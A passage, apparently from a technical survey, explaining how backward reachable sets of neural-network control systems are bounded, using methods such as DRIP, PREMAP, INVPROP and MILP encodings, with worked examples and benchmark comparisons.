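CROWN's bounds depend only on the region, so once a round returns the region it started from, every later round does the same. In the scalar example this happens at [−1, 1], the smallest interval that contains the backward reachable set.

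Refinement can also stall earlier. If every round uses slope 0, the bound stays at [−1, 2], and if every round uses the slope of the chord, the bound never improves on D. Changing the slope and continuing from the last bound can end such a stall.

In other cases, refinement reaches the exact set. For the target [−3, −2.5], the first round over D gives [−3, −0.5]. The neuron is off throughout this region, so the next round bounds the network exactly and returns [−3, −2.5].

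The bounds are nested, so they always approach some limit, but nesting does not determine how far that limit is from the true set. Everett and colleagues leave convergence to future work. On the double integrator, refinement with boxes and LPs stopped tightening the bounds after five rounds.

### DRIP: half-spaces from the faces of the target

*DRIP* gets past this stall by replacing the boxes with polytopes. Write the target set T again as the points y with Hy ≤ h, with one row of H for each face. CROWN can bound the whole closed-loop map as well as the controller alone, so Everett and colleagues apply it to Hf(x). Over a region R, this gives a matrix M and a vector m such that

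Mx + m ≤ Hf(x) for every x in R

If f sends x into T, then Hf(x) ≤ h, so Mx ≤ h − m. Each face of the target gives one half-space of present states, and the new outer bound is the intersection of R with these half-spaces. This step needs no LP, and the analyst doesn't have to guess good directions.

The directions suit the problem because they follow the motion of the system. If no neuron switches anywhere in R, CROWN is exact and the half-spaces are those of the exact polytope for that activation pattern. For example, suppose the double integrator's controller outputs 0 throughout R. A state then enters the obstacle when q + v is between 4.5 and 5 and v is between −0.25 and 0.25. These conditions describe a parallelogram with area 0.25, half that of the smallest box around it, and *DRIP* returns exactly its four sides.

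The next round needs bounds over a polytope, but CROWN normally works over a box. Putting a box around the polytope would discard the slanted sides. Everett and colleagues instead compute the polytope's corners v₁, …, v_k and write each state as a weighted average of them:

x = s₁v₁ + … + s_kv_k, with all sⱼ ≥ 0 and s₁ + … + s_k = 1

This formula is a linear layer, placed in front of the network with the weights s as its input. A linear function of s reaches its minimum when one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so CROWN only needs to compare these corners. In the last pass, CROWN stops the substitution at x, so the resulting half-spaces still describe states.

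For a neuron with input x₁ − x₂ and the thin diagonal strip in the unit square, the box gives limits of −1 and 1, while the strip's corners give −0.01 and 0.01. Using the corners makes the area of the triangle that relaxes this neuron 10,000 times smaller.

The published algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute a box around the any-control set with two LPs per coordinate.
2. Find the corners of the current outer bound.
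3. Run CROWN over the polytope with these corners, using the target's faces as directions.
4. Add the new half-spaces to the current bound and return to step 2, for a chosen number of rounds.

Everett and colleagues write that starting with the any-control set weakens earlier methods. Their own algorithm also starts with that set but replaces it in later rounds. The induction also works from D alone, so an analyst who doesn't trust the declared control limits can skip step 1. A variant called DRIP-HPoly omits the corners and puts a box around the polytope before each CROWN run, which may suit systems with more state variables. In *FABRIC*, Akinwande and colleagues extend refinement to nonlinear dynamics.

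Everett and colleagues tested each change separately on the double integrator, going five steps back from the target without splitting. Refinement alone reduced the error of BReach-LP but took more time. Adding the target's faces reduced both the error and the time, because closed-form half-spaces replaced many LPs. After five rounds, the bounds on the first three sets were nearly perfect, and the last two were still somewhat loose. The polytope regions then tightened those two. The complete algorithm's error was 371 times smaller than BReach-LP's, with a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds.

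The factor of 371 is for the set five steps back, where the errors of all the previous steps have accumulated. The improvement in a single one-step bound is probably much smaller.

### A one-step bound that proves safety at every step

Everett and colleagues also applied *DRIP* to the ground robot with the obstacle [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. They cut the obstacle into four equal squares, ran 15 rounds of refinement for each, and took the convex hull of the four results. This one-step outer bound lies inside the obstacle.

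A robot outside the obstacle is therefore also outside the bound, so its next position is outside the obstacle too. The same argument applies to every later position, so the robot can never enter the obstacle from outside, provided that it stays in the domain for which the bound holds. This proof takes one backward step, whereas the BReach-LP certificate for the same robot used nine steps and covered one set of initial states.

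Rober and colleagues prove this result in their longer article, where they describe the obstacle as an invariant set. It is invariant backward in time, meaning that every state that ever leads into the obstacle is already in it. The result doesn't imply that a robot inside the obstacle stays there.

### Cutting the region into cells

Splitting the region can exclude a gap in the middle of the backward reachable set, which refinement cannot do because it keeps one convex region. In the scalar example, the neuron switches at 0. If D is cut there and each half is bounded separately, the LPs return [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], which together are the exact backward reachable set.

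Splitting is sound because each cell's outer bound contains all the dangerous states in that cell. Splitting also usually tightens the affine bounds. *Closing the Loop* proves, for its own relaxation of nonlinear functions, that the bounds on the pieces are never looser than the bound on the whole. CROWN with adaptive slopes has no such guarantee, so it is safest for each cell to keep the half-spaces already known for the larger region.

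The result depends on where D is cut. The simplest scheme, a uniform partition, cuts D into cells of equal size. With two cells, the cut is at −0.5, and the union of the results is still [−1, 1]. Four cells give [−1, 1] again, because the LPs cannot exclude any state from the cell [−0.5, 0.75]. Eight cells give the exact set, but so does halving only the cell [−0.5, 0.75] of the four-cell partition, which makes five cells.

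Rober and colleagues use this idea in a guided partition of the any-control box:

1. Sample states at random, run the controller on them, and put a box Q around those that enter the target.
2. Take the cell that extends furthest from Q.
3. If it contains dangerous samples, cut it so that all of them end up on one side. Otherwise, cut it in half.
4. Drop any cell whose LP constraints have no solution, and return to step 2 until the budget of cells runs out.

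The final bound has to contain Q, so cutting inside Q would not shrink the box. The samples affect only where the cuts are made, and the guarantee does not depend on them. Because the method is designed to produce one box, it would not search for the gap between −0.5 and 0.5 in the scalar example.

On the double integrator, guided partitioning matched the error of a 100 × 100 uniform grid in 2 seconds. A 12 × 12 uniform grid took 5 seconds and had a larger error. The difference was larger for a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two layers of 20 neurons. The coarsest uniform grid that proved safety had five cells per coordinate, or 15,625 in all, and took 1,365 seconds. The guided method took 28 seconds with a limit of 750 cells.

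For the quadrotor, too, the one-step bound lay inside the target, so one step sufficed. But this target restricts velocities as well as positions, with each velocity between −1 and 1, so the proof covers only arrivals with velocities in that range.

### Cutting the target as well

An analyst can also split the target set into pieces and compute an outer bound on the backward reachable set of each piece. Every state that enters the target enters one of its pieces, so the union of these bounds is an outer bound for the whole target.

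For a single step, splitting the target set T often helps less than splitting the region over which the network is bounded. In the scalar example, each half of T still has predecessors on both sides of 0. For the double integrator, quartering the obstacle reduces the any-control box from 2 × 2.5 to 1.5 × 2.25 for each quarter. Even if the obstacle were a single point, the box would still measure 1 × 2, because the range of allowed controls alone spreads the possible previous states that far.

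*A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) explains that the benefit appears over several steps. When the paper's LPs go two steps back, they use affine bounds on the controller for both steps. Cutting the any-control box into cells tightens the bounds for the earlier time step. For the later one, the LPs must use a single pair of affine bounds that holds over the whole outer bound already computed. Cutting the box into more cells cannot remove the resulting error.

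Splitting the target makes these intermediate outer bounds smaller, which tightens the affine bounds over them. The hybrid algorithm, HyBReach-LP⁺, splits the target uniformly and then splits the any-control box of each piece. In the same computing time, it had almost ten times less error than either kind of splitting alone.

### Cutting at the neurons: PREMAP

In the scalar example, the best cut is the point where the neuron switches. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this. Its algorithm picks an undecided neuron and separates the states that turn it on from those that turn it off. The neuron is linear within each part, so its relaxation error disappears. The algorithm can also cut along state coordinates, but the user must choose one kind of cut for the whole run.

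Like *DRIP*, *PREMAP* turns each face of the target into a half-space of inputs. It computes one polytope per cell and returns their union, so the result can have gaps. A separate run with the affine bounds reversed computes inner bounds.

At each step, the algorithm uses samples to find the cell with the largest excess volume. For cuts along coordinates, it tries every coordinate and compares the resulting polytopes. Counting only the samples inside them can undervalue a useful cut that brings no immediate gain, such as the cut at −0.5 in the scalar example. The score therefore also accounts for how close each sample is to being excluded. Compared with plain volume, this score reduced the number of polytopes in outer bounds by 51% and the time by 50%, averaged over three controllers.

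For neuron cuts, *PREMAP* uses the neuron whose on/off boundary divides the cell's volume most evenly. This boundary is flat for a neuron in the first layer, but in deeper layers it can bend, and a polytope cannot match it exactly. Zhang and colleagues write that any plane between the affine bounds on the neuron's input can separate the two parts. This is not safe in general for an outer bound, because a state where the neuron is on may lie on the "off" side of the plane. The calculation sets the neuron's output to 0 there, so both polytopes could miss the state. Letting the two polytopes overlap or cutting along coordinates avoids the problem.

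For small controllers, coordinate cuts also work better. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds on inner bounds that had to cover at least 75% of the true set:

| Controller's task | Coordinate cuts | Neuron cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 polytopes, 4.2 s | 106 polytopes, 12.6 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 36 polytopes, 35.1 s | 134 polytopes, 14.2 s |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 2 polytopes, 3.6 s | 226 polytopes, 34.9 s |

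Cutting the region along one coordinate can remove the relaxation error of several neurons at once, while a neuron cut removes it for only one. Bounding the spacecraft controller took longer with coordinate cuts because trying every coordinate is slow. Neuron cuts become necessary for inputs such as images, which have hundreds of coordinates.

These experiments analyze only the controller, so the sets contain the states in which it selects a certain action, not the states from which the system enters an obstacle. To bound a backward reachable set with *PREMAP*, the analyst has to supply a network that computes the next state, as is also necessary with verifiers that accept only networks.

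Outer bounds were easier to compute than inner ones. For the formation task, whose controller has two layers of 256 neurons, an outer bound within 25% of the true volume took 43 polytopes and 42 seconds on the largest region tested. An inner bound with 75% coverage took 677 polytopes and 590 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared *PREMAP* with INVPROP, the method of Kotha and colleagues that uses the target to tighten the limits on the neurons. On a small parking network with two inputs, INVPROP was both tighter and faster, with a ratio of 1.06 in 0.8 seconds against 1.08 in 1.1 seconds. (The ratio is the bound's volume divided by the true volume.) An exact method needed 53 minutes. For the larger controllers, they used a newer implementation of INVPROP:

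| Controller's task | INVPROP | *PREMAP* |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | ratio 1.12, 225 s | ratio 1.24, 6 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | ratio 1.38, 358 s | ratio 1.25, 50 s |
| Joining an aircraft formation | ratio 1.88, 361 s | ratio 1.23, 9 s |

*PREMAP* was much faster on all three, but INVPROP's bound is tighter for the cart, contrary to the paper's statement that *PREMAP* was also more precise on all of them. *PREMAP* stops at a ratio of 1.25, so the cart results do not show which method would reach 1.12 sooner. The two ideas are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues suggest combining *PREMAP*'s choice of cuts with INVPROP's tighter limits.

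### BernBRS and networks with polynomial activations

In November 2026, Albool and Shoukry presented *BernBRS*, an algorithm that computes inner and outer bounds in the same run and chooses between coordinate and neuron cuts as it goes. It applies to networks whose neurons use Bernstein polynomials, not to ReLU networks. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted sum of fixed basis polynomials on an interval, and its values there always lie between its smallest and largest weights, so bounding a neuron takes little computation.

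In each cell, *BernBRS* computes two parallel affine bounds for every face of the target, L(x) below and U(x) above. States with U(x) ≤ h on every face certainly enter the target, so the algorithm adds them to the inner bound. States with L(x) > h on some face certainly miss the target, so the algorithm discards them. The remaining states are undecided and stay in the outer bound.

Because the two bounds are parallel, the gap between them is the same throughout the cell. The gap is exactly the sum, over the neurons, of each neuron's relaxation error multiplied by its effect on the face. The algorithm estimates how much each possible cut would reduce this sum and makes the cut with the largest estimated reduction. Coordinate cuts tend to work better when there are few inputs and neuron cuts when there are many, which agrees with the *PREMAP* results.

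Albool and Shoukry checked the bounds against a fine grid on random networks with two inputs and found no point on the wrong side of either bound in 859 trials. They also compared *BernBRS* with the CROWN-based method of Rober and colleagues, which they rebuilt for Bernstein activations and extended to inner bounds. On image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, the rebuilt method found no inner bound in any of 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer bound was the whole input box. *BernBRS* did better with about 400 cuts per run. For one set of handwritten-digit classifiers with four layers of 100 neurons, its outer bound was on average about 1.4 times as large as the true set, while the whole box was 2 times as large.

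This is a weak test against ReLU methods. The method of Rober and colleagues was designed for systems with a few state variables and splits the region only along coordinate axes. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 coordinates, and halving each one once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. Albool and Shoukry left out *PREMAP* and INVPROP because neither covers Bernstein activations. They also didn't train a ReLU network for the same task and bound it with either tool, so their results don't show whether a Bernstein controller is easier to bound than a comparable ReLU controller.

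The experiment closest to backward analysis of a controller used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The controller had one layer of 128 Bernstein neurons, and the robot fell in 8 of 50 runs. For five of these falls, *BernBRS* computed inner and outer bounds on the states that lead to the fall, from 1 to 20 steps back. The bounds hold for a linear approximation of the robot's motion along each recorded run, not for the simulator.

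To use *BernBRS* on an existing ReLU controller, an engineer would first have to train a Bernstein network to imitate it. The bounds would apply to the Bernstein network, so the engineer would also have to install that network in place of the original controller.

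## Using the target set to tighten bounds inside the network

Refinement and splitting both tighten the bounds on the network by shrinking the region of states over which CROWN computes them. The bounds on each neuron still depend only on that region and the layers before the neuron. In a backward query, the first region is the whole domain or the any-control box, and bounds that hold for all of it can be almost useless.

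Kotha and colleagues illustrate the loss with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for x in [−2, 2], with the target [1, 1.02]. The first neuron's input is x. The domain alone limits it to [−2, 2]. The target alone gives x ≤ 1.02, because neither term can be negative, but no lower limit, because ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input. Together, the domain and the network's structure give tighter limits. If x were negative, the sum would be below 1, so x ≥ 0. The sum is then 2x + 1, so x ≤ 0.01. The true interval [0, 0.01] is about 300 times narrower than [−2, 1.02], the overlap of the two separate results.

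Their algorithm, INVPROP, uses the domain and the target together whenever it bounds a neuron.

### Turning the target into a penalty

With the target set T written as Hy ≤ h, the backward query minimises c·x over the states x in D with Hf(x) ≤ h. INVPROP moves the target from the constraints into the objective. It chooses a number γᵢ ≥ 0 for each face and bounds the minimum of

c·x + γ·(Hf(x) − h) over all x in D

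This expression is the Lagrangian of the query, and the numbers γᵢ are its multipliers. A state that violates a face incurs a penalty proportional to the violation.

To see why the result is a valid bound, take any state x that enters T. Then Hf(x) − h has no positive entry, so the second term is at most 0 and

c·x ≥ c·x + γ·(Hf(x) − h) ≥ the minimum over D

The minimum is therefore a lower bound on c·x for every dangerous state, and so is any lower bound on the minimum that a verifier can prove. This holds as long as no γᵢ is negative. A poor choice of γ gives a loose half-space, but that half-space still contains every dangerous state, so it is safe to stop searching for a better γ early.

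Setting γ = 0 removes the target set from the calculation. The bound on c·x is then the limit that D already provides, and the same calculation for a neuron's input gives ordinary bound propagation.

In the scalar example, an upper limit on x comes from minimising −x. The face that matters is f(x) ≥ −1, which we write as −1 − f(x) ≤ 0. Since f(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x), the Lagrangian is

−x + γ(−1 − f(x)) = −(1 + γ)x + 2γ·ReLU(x) − γ

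The weight on the ReLU is positive, so CROWN replaces the ReLU with a lower line ax, where the slope a is between 0 and 1. Minimising the resulting linear function over D = [−3, 2] gives these upper limits on x:

| γ | Slope 0 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |

With γ = 1 and slope 1, the terms in x cancel and leave −1, which gives the exact limit x ≤ 1. With slope 0, every positive γ gives a looser bound than D. The multipliers and slopes therefore need to be optimised together.

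### An equivalent forward problem

The Lagrangian has no constraint on the network's output, so bounding the Lagrangian is an ordinary forward problem. The network to verify is f followed by one more linear layer, with an extra connection that carries x from the input to the output. When the quantity to bound is a neuron's input instead of c·x, the extra connection starts at that neuron's layer.

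An analyst can therefore implement a simple version of the method with α,β-CROWN by fixing γ, writing the Lagrangian as a function, and using the tool's bound computation mode to compute a lower bound on it. In the scalar example with γ = 1, the function is −2x + 2·ReLU(x) − 1. Its minimum over D is −1, which certifies x ≤ 1.

Even the exact minimum of the Lagrangian can leave a gap, however. Take T = [−3, −2.5], for which the true upper limit on x is −2.5. The face f(x) ≤ −2.5 gives the function

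−x + γ(2.5 − |x|)

At x = 2 the next state misses T by 0.5, and the function equals −2 + 0.5γ. At x = −3 the next state satisfies the constraint with 0.5 to spare, and the function equals 3 − 0.5γ. Raising γ increases the first value but lowers the second. Both equal 0.5 at γ = 5, so the best limit from this face is x ≤ −0.5.

As in domain refinement, a second round over [−3, −0.5] closes the gap, here with γ = 1.

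### Working back through the layers

Suppose that f is a network with M hidden layers that computes the next state, so f(x) = Wᴹzᴹ + bᴹ. INVPROP works from the output back to the state, as CROWN does, and keeps a weight for each neuron and a running constant C:

1. Start with the weights p = (HWᴹ)ᵀγ on the outputs of the last hidden layer and the constant C = γ·(Hbᴹ − h).
2. Replace the weight pⱼ on each neuron's output with a weight qⱼ on its input, using the neuron's limits lⱼ and rⱼ:
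   - if the neuron is always on, qⱼ = pⱼ
   - if it is always off, qⱼ = 0
   - if it is undecided and pⱼ ≥ 0, qⱼ = aⱼpⱼ for any slope aⱼ from 0 to 1
   - if it is undecided and pⱼ < 0, qⱼ = pⱼrⱼ/(rⱼ − lⱼ), and C changes by −pⱼlⱼrⱼ/(rⱼ − lⱼ)
3. If W and b are the weights and biases that produce these inputs, add q·b to C. The weights on the previous layer's outputs are Wᵀq. Repeat step 2 for that layer.
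4. At the state, add c to the weights. The bound is C plus the minimum of the resulting linear function over the box D.

Setting c = 0 and adding 1 to a neuron's weight qⱼ when the calculation reaches its layer gives a lower bound on the neuron's input. Adding −1 instead and reversing the sign of the result gives an upper bound. If γ = 0, every weight from the later layers is 0, and the remaining steps are the same as in CROWN.

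The calculation needs only matrix products and sign checks, not an LP solver. For the same neuron limits, it cannot give a tighter bound than an LP built on the triangle relaxation, but it can match that LP in the scalar example. Each bound has its own multipliers and slopes, so the upper bound can use slope 1 and the lower bound slope 0. With γ = 1 in both calculations, the result over D is [−1, 1]. CROWN with a single slope could not get both bounds from D in one round.

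Kotha and colleagues improve the multipliers and slopes by gradient ascent, starting with multipliers of 0.025 and slopes of 0.5. They keep every multiplier nonnegative and every slope between 0 and 1.

The scalar example shows that such a search can stall. When γ is small, the bound for slope a is x ≤ 2 + (3 − 4a)γ, so raising γ helps only if a is above 0.75. If the search uses only the face f(x) ≥ −1, small gradient steps from a = 0.5 push γ to 0. The slope then has no effect on the bound, so the search stays at x ≤ 2. Starting from slope 1 avoids this here. In general, an analyst can try several starting points and keep the tightest bound, because every bound found this way is valid.

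### Why one pass is not enough

In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so one pass from input to output computes them all. INVPROP also uses the relaxations of later neurons, which tighten as the bounds on earlier neurons tighten, so it has to revisit every layer several times.

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) shows the effect. With the best multipliers and slopes in each round, the limits on x are:

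| Round | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| start | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.014 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.004 | 0.01 |

After the second round, the input to the second neuron, x + 1, lies between 0.986 and 1.01. That neuron is then always on and needs no relaxation, which helps the third round tighten the limit on the first neuron.

The full algorithm is:

1. Compute initial limits for all neurons with a cheap forward method.
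2. Go from the last hidden layer to the input. In each layer, improve the lower and upper limits of all neurons in parallel by gradient ascent.
3. Improve the bound on c·x for every chosen direction c.
4. Return to step 2 while the bounds on c·x keep improving. If they stop improving, finish or split the domain.

The neuron limits do not depend on the direction c, so all directions share them. Once INVPROP has tightened the limits, each additional half-space requires only one more short optimisation. This helps when the outer bound has many sides, such as the 40 in the paper's two-dimensional tests.

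The tightened limits hold for every state that enters T, but not for every state in D. In the two-neuron network, the final limits on x exclude x = 1, although 1 is in the domain and the first neuron's input there is 1. Excluding it is safe because x = 1 does not enter the target. As in domain refinement, the proof that each round is valid covers only states that enter T, so an analyst cannot safely reuse these limits for a different target.

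The multipliers can also be used to prove that no state enters T. If T is [1, 2] in the scalar example, the relevant term is γ(1 − f(x)). With slope 0.5, the lower bound on 1 − f(x) is 1 throughout D, so the bound on any c·x grows without limit as γ grows. Since c·x is bounded on D, the backward reachable set must be empty.

Domain refinement also uses the target set to tighten the bounds on neurons, but only by shrinking the region of states. If the dangerous states form the thin diagonal strip in the unit square, refinement with boxes cannot tighten the bounds on a neuron with input x₁ − x₂. *DRIP* can, but only by computing the corners of a slanted polytope, whereas INVPROP can tighten them directly.

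### Tests on the double integrator and a quadrotor

Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP on the double integrator, going ten steps back from the obstacle. They wrote the closed-loop map as a network with hidden layers of 12 and 7 neurons and chained ten copies of it. Each longer chain reused the bounds from the previous one, and INVPROP used the original obstacle to tighten the bounds on the new layers. Each outer bound was a polygon with 40 sides at equally spaced angles.

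The volume ratios given earlier, 1.46 for INVPROP and 4,021 for ReBReach-LP, come from the tenth step of this test. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds without splitting the region, and ReBReach-LP took 42.9 seconds with splitting.

This comparison does not isolate the benefit of using the target inside the network. ReBReach-LP returns boxes, so some of the excess in its bounds may come from their shape, and errors over ten steps enlarge the difference. Measurements of INVPROP alone are more informative. At the tenth step, repeated tightening reduced the total width of the limits in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude. The volume of the outer bound fell by four orders of magnitude, even though the same 40 directions were used throughout.

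The INVPROP paper leaves out *DRIP* because its implementation was numerically unstable over ten steps. The paper reports that INVPROP also did better in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures. It is therefore unclear how the two methods compare on a single step, where *DRIP*'s bounds were already close to exact.

The second test used the quadrotor from the longer article by Rober and colleagues, with three positions, three velocities and three control inputs. After clipping, the closed-loop network had hidden layers of 26, 26, 9 and 9 neurons. The obstacle was a box with sides of length 2 in all six coordinates. Each method went one step back and bounded the three positions:

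| Method | Cells | Volume of the position box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | 1 | 64 | 11.8 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | 0.064 | 662 s |
| INVPROP | 1 | 0.0000249 | 214 s |

Cubes with these three volumes would have sides of length 4, 0.4 and about 0.03. INVPROP achieved the smallest box without splitting, in about a third of the time ReBReach-LP needed with 15,625 cells.

However, the time advantage is over a uniform grid. Guided partitioning had already certified this quadrotor in 28 seconds, so INVPROP's much smaller box does not change the certification result.

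A third test bounded the set of inputs that a small classifier treats as familiar, which is not convex. INVPROP's ratio was 4.39 after 3.8 seconds. Using exact MILP queries to compute the same kind of convex bound reduced the ratio to 1.47 but took 26 minutes. Splitting the input square into four parts and running INVPROP on each gave 1.14 in 12 seconds. Here, the four bounds were tighter than the single convex bound from exact optimisation because their union could follow the shape of the set.

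### INVPROP in current verifiers

α,β-CROWN includes INVPROP, which also helps with forward verification. To prove that a classifier gives the right label, a verifier can use the wrong labels as the target set and tighten the neurons' bounds for inputs that would produce them. If no such input exists, the constraints eventually contradict each other.

The gains there were smaller than in backward analysis. On 200 handwritten digits across four networks, the number of proofs rose from 149 to 154. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 48 of 116 difficult properties by itself and 54 with INVPROP. For the detector, INVPROP tightened bounds in only the last two intermediate layers, because the computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the depth.

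INVPROP is now part of auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN. Zhang and colleagues also used this version to compute inner bounds. For each face of the target, they computed an outer bound on the inputs that violate that face's constraint. Any input in the domain outside all these bounds must reach the target. On their parking network, the inner bounds covered 91% of the true set on average and took 2.4 seconds, while *PREMAP* covered 95% in 1.1 seconds.

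The control tutorial by Li and colleagues uses auto_LiRPA for forward but not backward reachability. For a backward set, an engineer can still build the Lagrangian by hand as described above.

A way to use the target with less computation is to turn it into inequalities on the state. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) added this to α,β-CROWN in *Clip-and-Verify*. Bound propagation already produces affine bounds on the output, and the verifier uses them to identify and remove inputs that cannot violate the property. In the scalar example, this shrinks the domain to [−1, 2], as the first round of domain refinement does.

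*Clip-and-Verify* has two versions of this step. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box with a closed-form formula and recomputes all neuron limits from stored affine bounds. On one large network, this took 0.3 seconds per cell, compared with 10 seconds for propagating the bounds again. Complete clipping minimises each selected neuron's stored affine bound subject to the new inequalities. It gives each inequality a Lagrange multiplier and optimises one multiplier at a time. For a single inequality, sorting at most n candidate values, where n is the number of inputs, gives the exact optimum.

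The multipliers serve the same purpose in clipping as in INVPROP, but clipping loses some information. INVPROP can choose new slopes for each neuron when it passes the target back through the later layers. Clipping passes the target back once, with the slopes already in use, and keeps only the resulting inequalities, which makes it fast enough to repeat in millions of cells.

Zhou and colleagues found that complete clipping reduced the number of cells from 142 million to 5.3 million on a benchmark of stable controllers, and the time from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, it halved the number of cells but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. With complete clipping, α,β-CROWN finished a stability proof for a planar quadrotor in 22 hours, but it could not finish in three days without clipping. These results come from forward proofs, so they don't measure how much clipping would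 tighten a backward reachable set.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) extends INVPROP's theorem to other activation functions and uses it to tighten the relaxation by bounding combinations of neurons. Two neurons may each be able to reach a high output, but not on the same input. Relaxing each neuron with its own triangle cannot capture this restriction, so the method selects two or three neurons and computes inequalities that link them. To tighten an inequality, it bounds each on/off combination of these neurons separately and keeps the loosest bound, which is valid for every combination.

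The number of such inequalities grows quickly as more neurons are linked. Each set of bounding lines requires 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz therefore link only a few neurons and keep ordinary relaxations for the rest. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries about image classifiers, compared with 202 for the standard version. With nearly all the neurons linked, it solved only 94, mainly because the method took too long. The tests do not separate the benefit of linking neurons from that of using the output constraint, and they include no controllers.

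*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised decision trees to learn regions of inputs. To handle larger problems, it gives statistical rather than certain guarantees on the regions' accuracy and coverage. Such a region may help find dangerous states, but it may miss some, so it cannot replace an outer bound in a safety proof.

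## Nonlinear dynamics and disturbances

Most of the methods described so far rely on the linear equation x⁺ = Ax + Bu + d, but many vehicles have nonlinear dynamics. For example, a ground robot that drives at speed v in direction θ for one second moves by v·cos θ along one axis and v·sin θ along the other, and both expressions are nonlinear. With such terms in the dynamics, the backward query is no longer a MILP, even though the standard encoding still represents every ReLU exactly.

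For example, let x⁺ = x² + u with u = −2·ReLU(x), D = [−2, 2] and T = [1, 2]. If x ≥ 0, the next state is x² − 2x, which stays between −1 and 0, so it never enters T. If x < 0, the control is 0 and the next state is x². The backward reachable set is therefore [−√2, −1].

The only nonlinear constraint in the query is y = x², where x is the state. Its solutions form a curve, which a MILP with finitely many 0–1 variables cannot represent exactly because it can describe only finite unions of polyhedra.

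Replacing the curve with straight segments is unsafe because it can exclude valid points. For example, the segments through (−2, 4), (0, 0) and (2, 4) give y = 2|x|, and the query then returns [−1, −0.5], which omits −1.2 even though (−1.2)² = 1.44 lies in T. Bounding the curve from both sides and letting the solver choose any y between the bounds avoids this problem.

### Enclosing a function of one variable

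Over [−2, 0], the secant −2x joins the ends of the curve and lies above it. The tangent at −1 is −2x − 1, which lies below it. The same construction on [0, 2] gives

2|x| − 1 ≤ x² ≤ 2|x| for every x in D

For x ≥ 0, the constraints now allow next states from −1 to 0, which are still outside T. For x < 0, they allow next states from −2x − 1 to −2x. This range overlaps [1, 2] exactly when x is between −1.5 and −0.5, so the query returns [−1.5, −0.5], which contains the whole backward reachable set.

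Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, describe how OVERT, an algorithm from 2022, constructs such bounds automatically for a function of one variable:

1. Find the points where the second derivative is 0 and cut the interval there, so that the function is either convex or concave on each part.
2. Where the function is convex, use secants as the upper bound and tangents as the lower bound. Where it is concave, swap them.
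3. Place the breakpoints so that the area between each bound and the function is as small as possible.

OVERT also makes both bounds meet the function at the ends of each part, so its lower bound for x² would differ slightly from the one above. More pieces tighten the bounds but require more 0–1 variables.

Dynamics usually involve several variables, so the analyst first rewrites each coordinate of the next state as a chain of affine functions and nonlinear functions of one variable. Products can be handled with the identity

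vc = ((v + c)² − (v − c)²)/4

With c = cos θ, the term v·cos θ then needs one cosine and two squares, each with its own pair of bounds.

### BReach-MILP and a fault it exposed

BReach-MILP, the nonlinear algorithm in the longer article by Rober and colleagues, combines these bounds with exact ReLU constraints. For one step, it works as follows:

1. Run OVERT on the dynamics over the whole domain D and all allowed controls U.
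2. Solve MILPs to find a box around the any-control set.
3. Run OVERT again over this box, which gives tighter bounds and fewer constraints.
4. Add the MILP encoding of the controller, then minimise and maximise each coordinate.

Unlike in the linear method, the network contributes no error. The remaining sources are the bounds on the dynamics and the box shape.

The algorithm relies on the any-control set to shrink the region, but that set may not be any smaller. In the example with x², the controls range over [−4, 0], and a control of −2 can take both −2 and 2 into T. The any-control box is therefore all of D, and rerunning OVERT leaves the result at [−1.5, −0.5].

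Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on a nonlinear version of their ground robot, whose controller outputs a speed and a heading. The controller had three hidden layers of 10 neurons and learned from about a million examples to steer around the obstacle. None of the nine outer bounds overlapped the initial states to the left of the obstacle, so the algorithm certified the robot as safe.

The bounds nevertheless extended steadily to the right of the obstacle, which the linear robot's bounds had not done. This led the researchers to a fault in the controller. They had expressed headings as angles from 0 to 2π, where 0 and 2π both mean "right". To the right of the obstacle, the robot should drive away with a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between these states its output passes through π, which points the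 robot left, toward the obstacle. Simulations confirmed that the robot enters the obstacle in one step from some of these states.

The certificate was still correct because the robot started on the other side. If the researchers had expressed headings as angles from −π to π, the fault would have appeared on the left, where the dangerous states would have reached the initial states.

Rober and colleagues also describe a hybrid version that sometimes puts several time steps into one MILP. Later work calls it HyBReach-MILP and uses it as the baseline.

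### Polyhedral enclosures for several variables

BReach-MILP keeps every intermediate quantity, such as v + c, as a separate variable linked to the others by constraints. This is precise, but the MILP grows with the number of operations. *Polyhedral Enclosures* instead combines the bounds on the parts of each coordinate's nonlinear function into one pair of bounds on the whole function.

A polyhedral enclosure starts from a grid of points over the domain, with a lower and an upper bound at each point. A triangulation divides the domain into simplices, which are intervals in one dimension, triangles in two and tetrahedra in three. Inside a simplex, each bound is a weighted average of its values at the corners. The region between the two bounds is a polytope, and the enclosure is the union of these polytopes. Akinwande and colleagues use Delaunay triangulations, in which no grid point lies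 inside the sphere through a simplex's corners. On a grid, this keeps every simplex within a single cell.

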